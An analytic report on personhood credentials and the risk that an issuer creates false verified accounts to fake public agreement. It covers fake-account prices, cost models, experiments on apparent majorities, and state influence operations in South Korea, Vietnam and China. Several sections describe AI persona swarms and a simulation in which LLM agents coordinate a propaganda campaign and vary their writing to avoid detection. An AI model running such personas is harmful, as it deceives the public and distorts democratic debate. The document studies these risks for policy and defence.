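Readers have good reason to consider how many people agree. Suppose Ines is undecided about a factual claim, and each forum member is independently right 60% of the time. If one member endorses the claim, the odds that it is true become 1.5 to 1. If ten do, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. But if one operator runs all ten accounts, their endorsements are no stronger evidence than one, and they are no evidence at all if the operator would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true.

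*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that one operator could run a swarm of thousands of AI personas that keep their own identities and memories, coordinate with one another and adapt to how people respond. The personas could join communities, vary their writing to avoid detection and test messages continuously. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect that a swarm could create the illusion of majority agreement within days, and that people would update their opinions in response.

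A credential scheme could make this deception more effective for the issuer. If a forum admits only verified people, Ines has good reason to treat a row of agreeing comments as independent, whereas she should discount them on a forum full of bots. She would then extend that trust to the issuer's accounts.

Evidence from a real operation is less alarming. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran a covert Twitter campaign to influence the US election. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and that it had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They cite research that includes *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). If the other 99% of users shared the remaining 30%, the average user in the most exposed group saw around 230 times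 as much as the average user outside it.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that human labour, crude messages and slow adjustment limited the operation, and that language models remove those limits. They are probably right about labour and message quality. But the Velez experiment suggests that people's limited attention is a separate constraint, which better writing may not overcome.

A credential might overcome it if services rank verified accounts higher. Schroeder and colleagues expect that, as AI-written posts flood people's feeds, ranking systems and readers will rely more on follower counts and blue ticks. They worry that this would favour celebrities and big brands, but an issuer that could give out badges would benefit too.

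#### A simulated campaign

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated an AI-run influence campaign on a small imitation of Twitter with 50 AI agents. Ten were operators, whose job was to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, with profiles based on real Twitter users.

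The researchers varied how organised the operators were. In the simplest version, operators knew only the goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised version, they met privately every five rounds to agree on a strategy.

Telling the operators who their teammates were had nearly as much effect on their coordination as letting them meet. In the simplest version, 82% of the operators' re-shares went to one another's posts. This rose to 96% when they knew their teammates and was 94% when they also held meetings. Ordinary agents re-shared the average operator post 0.75, 1.02 and 1.19 times in these three versions, respectively. But the ordinary agents did not comment more, and the operators' audience did not become more varied. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that a later run with 500 agents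 gave consistent results.

The simulation shows that AI agents can coordinate easily, but not that their coordination changes human opinions, because the ordinary users were AI agents too. Using a hashtag also doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it. Operators made up one in five accounts, a larger share than the one in twenty verified accounts on the forum that the dishonest issuer controlled in the earlier example.

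The operators also left traces that a platform could look for. Their posts scored about 0.9 on a similarity measure, against about 0.6 for ordinary agents, and they were around three times as likely to re-share the same posts as one another. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that platforms might hesitate to act because removing bots can reduce the number of active users they report.

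#### Experiments on majority opinion

Experiments with real people suggest that apparent agreement influences them, more on some questions than on others. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss a question about facts and a question about values in a group chat with three AI agents. All three agents disagreed with some participants throughout, while only one disagreed with others. In a third condition, one agent disagreed at first and the other two later joined it.

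On the factual question, unanimous disagreement changed opinions fastest and by the largest amount, and it quickly made people more confident in their answers. On the question about values, the changes were smaller and less consistent. A fake crowd may therefore do more to convince people that a policy has failed than that its aims are wrong.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from numbers alone, because three opposing agents also make more arguments than one. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly. They also considered whether the voices seemed independent. Personhood credentials show readers that accounts belong to different people, so false ones could reduce the suspicion that protected these participants.

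The proportion of AI agents in a group also matters. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents into groups. In each of 40 rounds, members paired up at random, described the same abstract shape, and then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Groups without AI agents gradually settled on a shared way of describing the shape.

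When one in eight group members was an AI agent, agreement rose by 8%, and people still led in choosing the descriptions. When one in three was an agent, the agents supplied about 61% of the words in the final descriptions, but agreement fell by 23%. When three in four were agents, the group converged again, but on the agents' way of describing the shape. People at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but adopted it as it became the group's norm. Labeling the agents as people might remove that early resistance, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

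People seldom have strong feelings about how to describe a shape, so these proportions may not hold for politics. But they suggest that small communities are more vulnerable. On a forum of 200,000, the issuer's accounts would be one in twenty, a smaller share than any in the experiment. On a town forum with 100 active members, 50 false accounts would make up a third of the active accounts.

### Whether a verified label makes people believe

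Schroeder and colleagues see some value in "proof of human" because they think better evidence of where accounts and messages come from could protect identity online without suppressing speech. They want policymakers to encourage tools such as cryptographic attestations. They also warn that proof of human is not enough alone, because some people lack identity documents, biometrics pose privacy risks, and verified accounts can be hijacked. They make regulating the market for fake engagement and influence campaigns a priority. Their objections don't include the possibility of an issuer creating verified accounts for its own use.

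Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares identical posts with and without a "verified human" label and measures what readers believe afterwards. The closest evidence comes from the ticks that social networks show beside some accounts, and it is mixed.

*Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (2019) reports two online studies, with 748 and 2,041 participants, of tweets from unfamiliar accounts. A verification tick had no significant effect on people's willingness to share a tweet, and most participants understood that a genuine account can post something false. Ofcom's *User ID verification* (2025), a study by the UK's communications regulator, also found that verification made little difference for general content. But participants were more likely to follow verified accounts that posted about politics. This would help an issuer even if it didn't change beliefs,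 because a new account needs followers to reach people.

Explaining what a verification badge means may lead people to trust posts too readily. *Virtual lab coats* tested the effect of attaching verified credentials, such as a professional qualification, to social media posts. Participants' first reactions were unpredictable, but after the researchers explained the badges, participants began to confuse a genuine source with a believable message. They found posts with a verified credential more credible even when the credential was irrelevant to the subject. A government or company that launched a personhood credential would have to explain it to the public, and so might encourage the same mistake.

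A badge's meaning can also change. BEUC, a European consumer group, argues that the blue tick on X still feels like a mark of trust because Twitter once used it to show that it had verified an account. Buterin thinks users now mostly ignore it. *Onions in the ATmosphere* (2026), which examines verification on the social network Bluesky, points out that a badge available to everyone would show only that an account belongs to its owner. A personhood credential is supposed to be available to nearly everyone, so it should be even weaker evidence that a post is true.

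But a personhood credential, unlike an ordinary tick, is meant to show that each account belongs to a different person. That could make 50 agreeing posts much more persuasive, even if it adds little to a single post, and the badge experiments did not test groups of agreeing accounts. Adler and colleagues imagine a discussion platform called Veritalk that uses personhood credentials so that members can stay anonymous and still know they are talking to real people. Members of such a site would not need to notice a badge, because they would already assume that each account was a separate person.

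Two experiments are missing. One would show people the same discussion with different numbers of agreeing comments, and tell only some of them that the site had verified every commenter as a separate person. The other would measure, on a working site, how many more people see a post when the site favours verified accounts. Without both, any estimate of what 10,000 verified accounts could achieve depends on a guess about the label's effect. The label might add almost nothing on a site where few people notice ticks, and much more on one like Veritalk.

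## Estimating the issuer's advantage over rivals

Comparing an issuer with a rival doesn't require knowing how many minds their accounts would change. A verified account does much the same work whoever runs it, so the comparison comes down to what each side pays. For a rival, such as a political campaign or a foreign government, one convincing fake person costs

(price of the account + running cost) ÷ share of accounts that survive

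The price is what the rival pays to buy an account or rent a credential. The running cost covers the AI model and internet addresses. Dividing their sum by the share of accounts that survive includes the cost of accounts that the service finds and removes. If an account costs $3 to buy and $1 to run, and half survive, each lasting account costs the rival $8.

The issuer pays no price, but it takes a risk that the rival doesn't:

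running cost ÷ share that survive + (chance of exposure × loss if exposed) ÷ number of false accounts

With the same running cost and survival rate, the issuer pays $2 plus the cost of the risk. If the risk were zero, it could run four accounts for the price of the rival's one. If verified accounts also reached twice as many people, its advantage over a rival with unverified accounts would be eight to one. A rival who rents credentials gets the same extra reach, so the issuer's advantage over that rival would stay at four to one.

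### What an ordinary fake account costs

Most services ask a new user to enter a code from a text message, and vendors sell these verifications in bulk. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the prices. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Worldwide, a verification averaged $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

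When the researchers bought verifications for American Facebook accounts, 21% of those from one large provider worked, compared with over 90% from another. If both had charged the average American price, a working verification would have cost about $1.24 from the first and at most $0.29 from the second.

Services also remove accounts later. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest yearly test by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. In autumn 2025 the Centre bought likes, comments, shares and followers for its own posts, identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them, and checked five weeks later which still existed. The platforms had removed 50.4% on average, up from about 13% in 2024. The last column below is the price of an account divided by the share that survived.

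| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Removed within five weeks | Price per surviving account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 1,788 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 8 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7 |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1 |

The last column is rough, because the prices and the removal rates come from different sets of accounts. It also overstates what a rival loses, because an account can be useful to the rival before the service removes it. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed nearly all the accounts, but about 70% of the engagement was still visible four weeks after the purchase.

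A whole X account costs 1.3 euro cents in this table, while a single text-message verification for X averages 10 US cents. The sellers may be offering old or poor accounts, but sharing could also explain the gap. *Identity Amortization* gives the arithmetic. If a phone number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account has further costs c of its own, then g accounts cost

K × (g ÷ m, rounded up) + g × c

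If a phone number costs 50 cents and can verify five accounts, and each account has 5 cents of other costs, then 100 accounts cost $15. A defender who assumed one number per account would estimate $55. At published prices for phone verification, this assumption overstates an attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

A personhood credential prevents most of this sharing. But a rented credential still opens one account at every service that accepts it, so a rival active on three services can divide the rent among three accounts.

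All these prices are for accounts without followers, and accounts with an audience cost far more. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 established accounts on sale for a total of $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. A few unrealistically high asking prices inflate that average, and the 1,590 sales with a disclosed price averaged about $730. The issuer has no advantage in getting an audience, since it too would have to buy or build one.

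### What a verified person costs

Few social media accounts advertised for sale are verified. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counted 185 verified accounts among 38,253 advertised, and all 185 were on YouTube. The best evidence on the price of a personhood credential concerns World, and it is limited.

In May 2023, The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* reported that people in China, who could not yet sign up for the project's token there, were buying credentials from elsewhere for as little as $30. The company acknowledged "a few hundred instances" and pointed out that the person who was scanned can go back to an Orb and reclaim the credential. A buyer who pays $30 and expects half the sellers to do this should expect to spend an average of $60 for each credential they keep.

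In April 2026, CoinGape reported that ZachXBT, a cryptocurrency investigator, had shared a screenshot of World accounts on offer at a much lower price, from $0.50 each. The screenshot shows only an asking price, and the accounts may have passed a weaker check than an iris scan. According to AMBCrypto, ZachXBT also said the real market was elsewhere, so $0.50 may not be the usual price.

The case for the scheme depends on whether a verified person costs closer to $30 or $0.50. The higher price is about 300 times that of an ordinary Facebook account, and the lower is about five times. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that guarantees like World's hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credential, or have software generate it.

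### What exposure would cost the issuer

Nobody has published an estimate of what an issuer would lose if the public discovered its false credentials. A rough proxy is the money an issuer raises on its reputation. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) describes one example, a July sale by the foundation behind World.

Suppose an issuer runs 10,000 false accounts and would lose $52 million if exposed, or $5,200 per account. A 1-in-100 chance of exposure then adds $52 to the expected cost of each account, a 1-in-1,000 chance adds $5.20, and a 1-in-10,000 chance adds $0.52. These amounts cover about the same range as the reported prices of World credentials. An issuer that saw a 1-in-100 chance of exposure would save money by renting credentials at $30, as its rivals do.

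The true loss could be much larger. The Block put the company's value at $3 billion in 2023, and if all of that were at stake, even a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing it would add $30 to the cost per account. But the loss falls on the company, and the person who adds the entries may be an employee who has a grudge or a buyer for the credentials. That employee risks being fired and perhaps prosecuted, but might reasonably think of the credentials as free.

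The issuer's loss is roughly the same whether it runs 1,000 false accounts or 100,000, so the loss per account is smaller in a large operation. This holds only until the extra accounts make discovery more likely, and that point depends on how well outsiders can audit the scheme.

### How much extra reach a verified account gets

X is the best-studied case, although its blue tick shows a paid subscription rather than a unique person. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined X's published ranking code. The 2023 version multiplied the score of a paying author's posts by four for the author's followers and by two for other viewers. The 2025 version no longer uses those multipliers, but it still feeds an author's verification status to the ranking model. The published code doesn't include the weight the model gives to that status.

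A higher score doesn't translate directly into more views, because each post competes with many others for a place in the feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) measured exposure on Twitter shortly before it became X and found a large effect from an interaction with Elon Musk, the platform's owner, but no detectable effect from paid verification.

The results for replies are different. Chen, Leitch and colleagues (2026), in *In Bad Faith*, collected 31,283 replies to popular posts by American news organisations and government agencies. Replies from verified accounts appeared at position 32.8 on average, compared with 59.8 for unverified accounts. Some of that gap may come from other differences between people who pay for a tick and people who don't. Still, if Ines reads only the first 40 replies under a news story, verified accounts will make up a larger share of what she sees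 than of all the replies.

Few services give users extra reach just for having a personhood credential, but Tinder does. *Gazing Into Sam Altman's Orb Now Proves You're Human on Tinder* reports that users who verify with World receive five free "boosts", each of which shows their profile to up to ten times as many people for 30 minutes. If people browse evenly through the day, the five boosts raise a profile's total exposure over a month by at most about 3%.

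Rivals can also buy reach directly. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran advertisements from fake accounts they had bought, and got 206,234 views for €130, or about €0.63 per thousand. This price suggests that views are cheap, and that a rival would find it hard to buy the appearance of many separate people.

### A worked example

Suppose that before a credential scheme starts, a group of services has 100,000 false accounts, of which the future issuer runs 10,000, or 10%. The services then require credentials. Most rivals drop out because they can't get enough of them, and 15,000 false accounts remain. The issuer has used false credentials to replace all of its own accounts, so it runs 10,000 of the 15,000, or 67%. The total has fallen by 85%, while the issuer's share has risen more than sixfold.

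Suppose that a lasting unverified account cost $0.20, so that the rivals' 90,000 accounts cost them $18,000. If they spend the same amount afterwards and get 5,000 accounts, each one costs $3.60. The example therefore assumes a rental price of $3.60, losses to removal included, which lies between the two reported prices for World credentials. Other prices give different results:

| Price per lasting rented account | Rivals' accounts | Total false accounts | Fall in total | Issuer's share |
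|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 36,000 | 46,000 | 54% | 22% |
| $3.60 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 85% | 67% |
| $30 | 600 | 10,600 | 89% | 94% |

Anything that makes credentials harder to rent reduces the number of false accounts and raises the issuer's share of them. As the rental price rises from $3.60 to $30, the total number of false accounts barely changes, because most of those that remain belong to the issuer.

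Rivals' costs may also rise before an election, while the issuer's would stay the same. The Cambridge researchers found that in the 30 days before national elections, the price of fake accounts rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, both of which show users which country a phone number comes from. The price of rented credentials could rise more steeply, because sellers of text-message verifications can plug in more SIM cards when demand rises, but only a limited number of people would rent out a credential.

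A government can also push prices up. After Russia banned people from registering accounts on others' behalf, vendors stopped selling verifications for Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling them for other countries.

The table assumes that rivals have a fixed budget, which suits a small campaign group better than a foreign government. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) similarly notes that in schemes where people pay to vouch for one another, a price most people can afford is a modest "cost of doing business" for a wealthy attacker. Matching the issuer's 10,000 accounts at $30 each would cost $300,000, which a hostile state could easily afford but a residents' association could not. The issuer's advantage is therefore largest over its domestic critics.

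*Extra reach.* In the example, extra reach for verified accounts doesn't change the issuer's share, because every remaining account is verified. It would matter if services kept unverified accounts but ranked verified ones higher. A rented account at $3.60 costs as much as 18 unverified ones at $0.20, so rivals would rent only if verification multiplied reach by more than 18. With the fourfold boost that X's code once gave, rivals would keep their 90,000 unverified accounts. The issuer's 10,000 would count as 40,000, or 31% of the reach of all false accounts. That is less than 67%, but the services would have as many false accounts as before.

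*Risk of exposure.* The risk of exposure decides whether the issuer creates false credentials at all, while the price of renting and the boost to reach change how much it dominates. With $52 million at stake and 10,000 accounts, forging has a lower expected cost than renting at $3.60 each only if the chance of exposure is below about 1 in 1,400. If the chance is higher, a company that decides by this calculation does better to rent like everyone else, and its advantage disappears. If it refuses to use fake accounts at all, only the rivals' 5,000 remain and the total falls by 95%.

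Risk of exposure is therefore the assumption that matters most, and it has the least evidence behind it. The rental price matters second most, since it moves the issuer's share from 22% to 94% over the range of reported prices. Extra reach is third and matters much less. In judging a scheme, it is therefore more important to ask who could discover a false credential, and what the issuer would lose if they did, than how prominently services will display the badge. An issuer might lose almost nothing if people can't leave it and its officials answer to nobody.

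### Fewer fake people, most of them the issuer's

The same figures support two opposite conclusions. Suppose the services in the example have a million genuine accounts. Before the scheme, one account in 11 was false. Afterwards, one in 68 is, so Ines encounters far fewer false accounts. The issuer also has no more accounts than before. Its accounts made up 0.9% of all accounts before the scheme and 1.0% afterwards, and their share of the false accounts rose only because other false accounts left.

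That calculation assumes verified accounts are no more convincing than unverified ones. If people trust verified accounts more, each remaining false account has more influence. The false accounts as a whole still lose influence unless readers give a verified account more than about 6.7 times the weight of an unverified one (100,000 ÷ 15,000), which seems unlikely given the mixed evidence on badges. But the issuer's own influence grows if readers give verified accounts any extra weight. If they give them twice the weight, the issuer's 10,000 accounts have as much influence as 20,000 unverified ones, while the total still falls from 100,000 to the equivalent of 30,000.

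The fall in the total should matter more where the harm comes from volume, as with spam and fraud. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that commercial bots still mostly amplify cryptocurrency scams, commercial promotion and other non-political material. An issuer has little reason to run scams, so the 85% fall is nearly all gain for a dating site or an online marketplace. The same is true for a gardening forum, or for discussion of any subject in which the issuer has no stake.

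The issuer's share should count for more when the issuer has a stake in the issue being debated. A government that issues credentials has a stake in every election, and a company that issues them has a stake in how the law treats digital identity. The share also matters more when the outcome depends on a count, as with a petition, because the issuer may be the only party with the means to fake support. People are wary of counts in a system where rival fakes cancel one another out, but they may not be wary of a verified count. That doesn't make a system full of fakes worth defending.

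Fake accounts are also spread unevenly, which averages don't show. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra, a company that tracks fake accounts, examined 3,622 profiles discussing the incident and judged 22% of them to be fake. If all the profiles had been genuine, an issuer could have reached the same proportion by adding about 1,000 verified accounts, leaving 9,000 for other subjects.

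## When the issuer is a state

A state risks less than a company if it is caught manipulating opinion, because its citizens can't easily switch to another issuer. It also produces the documents that prove who people are, and may employ soldiers, police and intelligence officers to influence opinion. South Korea, Vietnam and China have all tied online accounts to state-issued identity while state employees posted as ordinary citizens.

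None of these systems was a personhood credential as Adler and colleagues define it, because the state could find out who was behind an account. The three cases are good evidence of what a state does when it controls proof of identity and also runs influence operations, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a credential that hid the holder's identity even from the issuer.

### South Korea's real-name rule

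South Korea first required identity checks for some online posts in 2004, through its election law, and extended the requirement to large websites in 2007. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012), a user joining a portal or another large site submitted their resident registration number, which the state assigns to each citizen at birth. Other readers usually saw only a nickname, but the site could identify the user.

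South Korean politicians of both main parties wanted the law requiring real names online in order to curb libel, false rumours and abuse, after several celebrity suicides that many people blamed on malicious comments. By 2012, the law covered nearly 150 sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*).

The measured effect on abuse was small. According to the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, malicious comments fell from 13.9% of messages on portals in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, the rule's first full year, a drop of about one-fifteenth. The comparison has no control group, and mass protests in 2008 over imports of American beef filled the portals with angry comments, so the rule may have reduced abuse somewhat more than these figures suggest.

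The harms were easier to see. Foreign residents had no registration number, so they had to contact each site's administrator to prove who they were. Hackers targeted sites that collected the numbers, and in 2011 they stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and its sister site Cyworld. Twitter and Facebook were exempt from the rule, and Lee reports that critics of the government, including popular online pundits, moved to foreign services where they could stay anonymous.

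On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule. The eight judges found no proof that it had reduced libel or false information, and held that it discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment. A separate rule for election periods survived until January 2021, when the court found that it also violated the right to anonymous speech. That rule had required the interior minister and credit information companies to keep the results of identity checks and give them to the election commission on request (Constitutional Court of Korea, *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, 2021).

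### The intelligence service's comment operation

While the real-name rule was in force, a unit of the National Intelligence Service (NIS), the country's main spy agency, was secretly posting political comments, although the law forbids the NIS to interfere in domestic politics. According to Matriano's *Cyber Troops in Networked Korea*, the unit dates to 2009 and had more than 70 full-time officers. By 2012 it was also paying more than 3,500 civilians to comment, at a total cost of over $3 million a year.

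That is about $860 a year for each civilian. According to Freedom House's *South Korea*, a whistleblower who posted comments for the NIS in 2008 and 2009 reported earning $450 to $540 a month. Most of the 3,500 therefore probably posted only occasionally.

The operation came to light about a week before the presidential election of 19 December 2012. Acting on a tip from another agent, members of the opposition camped outside the flat of an NIS officer, who stayed inside for two days before letting police take her computers. Three days before the vote, the police announced that she had done nothing wrong. AP (2013) reports that Kwon Eun Hee, who had led the police investigation, later accused her superiors of making her team sharply cut the number of keywords it searched for on the computers. The police denied a cover-up. Park Geun-hye, the conservative candidate whom the comments favoured,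 won by a million votes.

Estimates of the operation's size rose for years afterwards. In spring 2013 the police attributed about 100 illegal comments to two agents and a civilian. Later that year prosecutors alleged thousands of comments and 1.2 million tweets. In August 2017 the NIS published its own inquiry, which found that the agency had run up to 30 teams for more than two years before the 2012 elections. According to the Taipei Times, the teams had orders to spread pro-government opinions and to brand opposing views as attempts by pro-North Korean forces to disturb the country.

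Nobody has shown that the comments changed the result. Some of the comments the police disclosed were hardly persuasive, such as one praising the outgoing president for making a record number of trips abroad.

Yoon and Kang (2016), in *When Censorship is not an option*, used prosecution documents to reconstruct how the operation worked. They argue that covert posting appealed to the agency because the law prevented it from censoring on a large scale. If they are right, strong protection for free speech doesn't make a state a safe issuer, because a government that can't censor its critics has more reason to post under the guise of ordinary supporters.

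### How the agents got their accounts

Most of the known accounts needed no false identity, because the agents could sign up for Twitter without any check. Global Voices' *Protests Erupt in South Korea Over Spy Agency's Electioneering* (2013) reports that the investigative newsroom Newstapa linked 658 Twitter accounts and 237,000 tweets to the NIS. More than a quarter of the tweets concerned domestic politics and the election. Most of the accounts disappeared soon after the case made headlines.

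On websites, the agents opened many accounts each. Lawyers for a Democratic Society, a nonprofit group, investigated Today Humor, a forum that chose its top posts by members' votes. It found that at least four people had created 73 IDs there since August 2012 and used them to cast more than 1,100 votes against posts unfavourable to Park. In its account of the investigation, AP does not say whose personal details, if any, they used to register. The real-name rule also ended in August 2012, so some of these accounts may never have faced an identity check.

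The military ran a similar operation until January 2013. The Supreme Court of Korea (2021) reviewed it in a ruling of 9 September 2021 on the former head of the Defense Security Command, the army's counter-intelligence body. The soldiers created Twitter accounts themselves, chose which tweets to repeat, and posed as ordinary citizens who supported the president.

These accounts describe agents, soldiers and paid civilians, all of them real people, and none mentions an invented entry in the resident register. They do not establish whether some agents signed up with another citizen's number, because the main cases concerned political interference, abuse of office and misuse of public money, and prosecutors did not need to trace each registration.

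The Supreme Court's ruling does document a different misuse of identity checks. In early 2011 the command collected the IDs of people who had criticised the president and the government, and ordered its investigators to get their identities from the portals. One officer feared that so many requests from a single unit would trouble the portals, so the command divided them among five units. It also sought the identities behind 18 IDs that had raised suspicions about the command. The court upheld the finding that these orders were an abuse of power.

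Unlinkable pseudonymity would have protected those critics, because the portal would have held only a nullifier and could not have identified them to investigators.

#### What a limit of one account would have changed

The real-name rule tied accounts to people but didn't limit each person to one account. With a personhood credential and a forum that allowed one account per person, the four people on Today Humor would have had four accounts. To keep all 73 accounts, the NIS would have needed 69 more people or 69 false credentials. Because the NIS could get as many accounts as it wanted without forging identities, the South Korean record can't show how the agency would have behaved if accounts had been scarce.

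Identity checks may also have made the comments more convincing. Access Now's *Fake comments by real soldiers* reports an argument by the digital rights group Open Net Korea that, because nearly all Korean portals verified their users, readers counted each ID as one person and took comments and likes as a fair measure of public opinion. This gave manipulators a reason to flood the comment sections. Open Net gives no data on how readers judged the comments, but its argument fits the concern about synthetic consensus.

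A blogger known as Druking also exploited that trust. In a later scandal, he used software to inflate the likes on comments on the portal Naver, allegedly to help the liberal candidate in the 2017 election.

*Political Astroturfing on Twitter* compared 1,008 accounts that court records tied to the NIS with ordinary accounts, and found that signs of coordination distinguished the agents better than the characteristics of any single account. The paper's explanation is that people who post under orders have little reason to do more than the minimum (a principal-agent problem), so they copy one another and post at similar hours. AI systems don't cut corners in the same way, so a state that used them might leave fewer of these traces.

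### What exposure cost the state

The consequences of exposure fell on individuals and came slowly. Won Sei-hoon, the former head of the NIS, received a suspended sentence in 2014. An appeal court increased it to three years in prison, the Supreme Court ordered a retrial, and in August 2017 the High Court sentenced him to four years. The Supreme Court later confirmed that he had run an illegal election campaign. By then Park had won the election, served four years and lost office over an unrelated corruption scandal.

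An appeal court gave the army commander a suspended sentence of eight months, and in 2021 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the appeal court had wrongly acquitted the commander over the Twitter operation. Kim Kwan-jin, a former defence minister, stood trial for ordering the military's Cyber Command to manipulate opinion. Daum's *Supreme Court Finds Kim Tae-hyo, the Incumbent First Deputy Director* reports that the Supreme Court returned part of that case to a lower court in 2022. President Yoon Suk-yeol pardoned Kim Kwan-jin in February 2024.

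In the earlier formula, an issuer's risk is the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss it would cause. The NIS was almost certain to be exposed eventually, but the loss came years after the benefit and fell mainly on people who had left office. An official who expects the ruling party to stay in power has even less to fear.

A full inquiry also depended on a change of government. Moon Jae-in, who lost in 2012, won the presidency in May 2017, and the NIS published its findings that August. A spokesman for the conservatives called the inquiry politically motivated. In a March ruling on the NIS's former leaders, the Supreme Court of Korea (2021) said the agency's secrecy makes it hard for other state bodies to monitor. So the most useful thing to know about a state issuer may be whether the government's opponents could win office and open the issuer's files.

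### Vietnam

The Vietnamese state requires identity checks and acknowledges running a force to influence opinion online. Decree 147, which took effect on 25 December 2024, requires social media companies to collect each user's full name, date of birth, and phone number or national ID number, and to give this information to the authorities on request (Altman-Lupu and Swanton, 2025, *An analysis of Decree 147 on social media*). Only users who have verified their accounts may post, comment or livestream. Platforms have 24 hours to remove content that the authorities declare illegal.

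The Ministry of Public Security issues the ID cards and can also demand the platforms' data. In January 2025 the government proposed giving it control of MobiFone, a state-owned company that serves about 30% of the country's mobile subscribers. With that control, the ministry could create verified accounts by activating its own phone numbers. Published descriptions of the system do not show it doing so.

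Vietnam's known influence force is made up of real people. In December 2017 General Nguyen Trong Nghia disclosed that the army had a unit of more than 10,000 people, called Force 47, to oppose what he described as wrong views online. Decree 147 would hardly hinder these soldiers, who have their own phones and ID cards, but it would hinder an anonymous critic, who must now give the platform a phone number that can be traced to them.

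Altman-Lupu and Swanton found that arrests for online activity rose from 48% of political arrests in 2019 to more than 80% in 2022, and that most of those arrested had no known history of activism. The decree therefore helps the government identify and silence real people more than it helps it create fake ones. In February 2025, it was still unclear how strictly the government would enforce the decree and how far foreign companies would comply.

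### China

China has gone further towards a state credential. The Cybersecurity Law has required online services to check users' identities since 2017. In July 2025 the government added a national system in which people register an identity document through a state app and receive a "network number", a string of characters that doesn't reveal their name. They can give participating platforms this number instead of their name and ID number. Officials say the system is voluntary.

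Like Ines's credential, the network number hides a user's identity from the forum. It doesn't hide it from the issuer, because the system links each number to one person and the Ministry of Public Security helps run it. The scheme therefore reduces the personal data companies hold but doesn't prevent the state from linking accounts to people. When the government published its draft in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that the system could be used to monitor what everyone does online.

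The best estimate of state-directed posting in China comes from a 2017 study by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. They analysed leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province, and found more than 43,000 fabricated posts, nearly all written by government employees. They estimated that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year nationwide. The posts rarely argued with critics. Most praised the country or the Communist Party, often in bursts when the authorities might have feared protests.

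A state that wants to change the subject needs volume more than it needs many apparent authors, and a state with millions of employees can produce that volume without inventing anyone. False credentials would be more useful for simulating agreement in a vote or petition, where each person counts once.

As of 2026, South Korea has repealed both of its real-name rules, while Vietnam and China have extended theirs. European Union governments are the closest to issuing credentials with strong privacy, and their digital identity wallets are due by the end of 2026. Porcelli's design for the wallets would protect dissidents better than China's system does, because the issuer could not see where people used their tokens.

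### Genuine papers for people who do not exist

Even states with strong legal protections issue real documents in false names. Australia's Crimes Act 1914 lets the heads of law enforcement and intelligence agencies authorise an officer to acquire and use an assumed identity. Government bodies that issue identity documents must then issue them in that identity on request, and a court can order a false entry in the register of births. Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure allows undercover police to use a lasting false identity and the authorities to produce the documents needed to maintain it. Since September 2021, South Korea has let police use false identities online when investigating sexual crimes against minors.

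These laws have legitimate purposes, such as infiltrating drug gangs, and they include limits on who can approve an identity and why. The limits haven't always held. Operation Herne, a British police inquiry, reported in 2013 on a London unit that had infiltrated protest groups for four decades. Of the 106 covert identities it examined, officers had built at least 42 from the birth records of dead children.

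Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, has used the same power abroad. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, British police named two suspects travelling as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. The investigative groups Bellingcat and The Insider obtained Russian passport records for both names. The passports were genuine, but their numbers were only three apart, neither man had a documented history before 2009, and Petrov's file carried an instruction not to release information about him. The investigators later identified the pair as Alexander Mishkin and Anatoliy Chepiga, both GRU officers.

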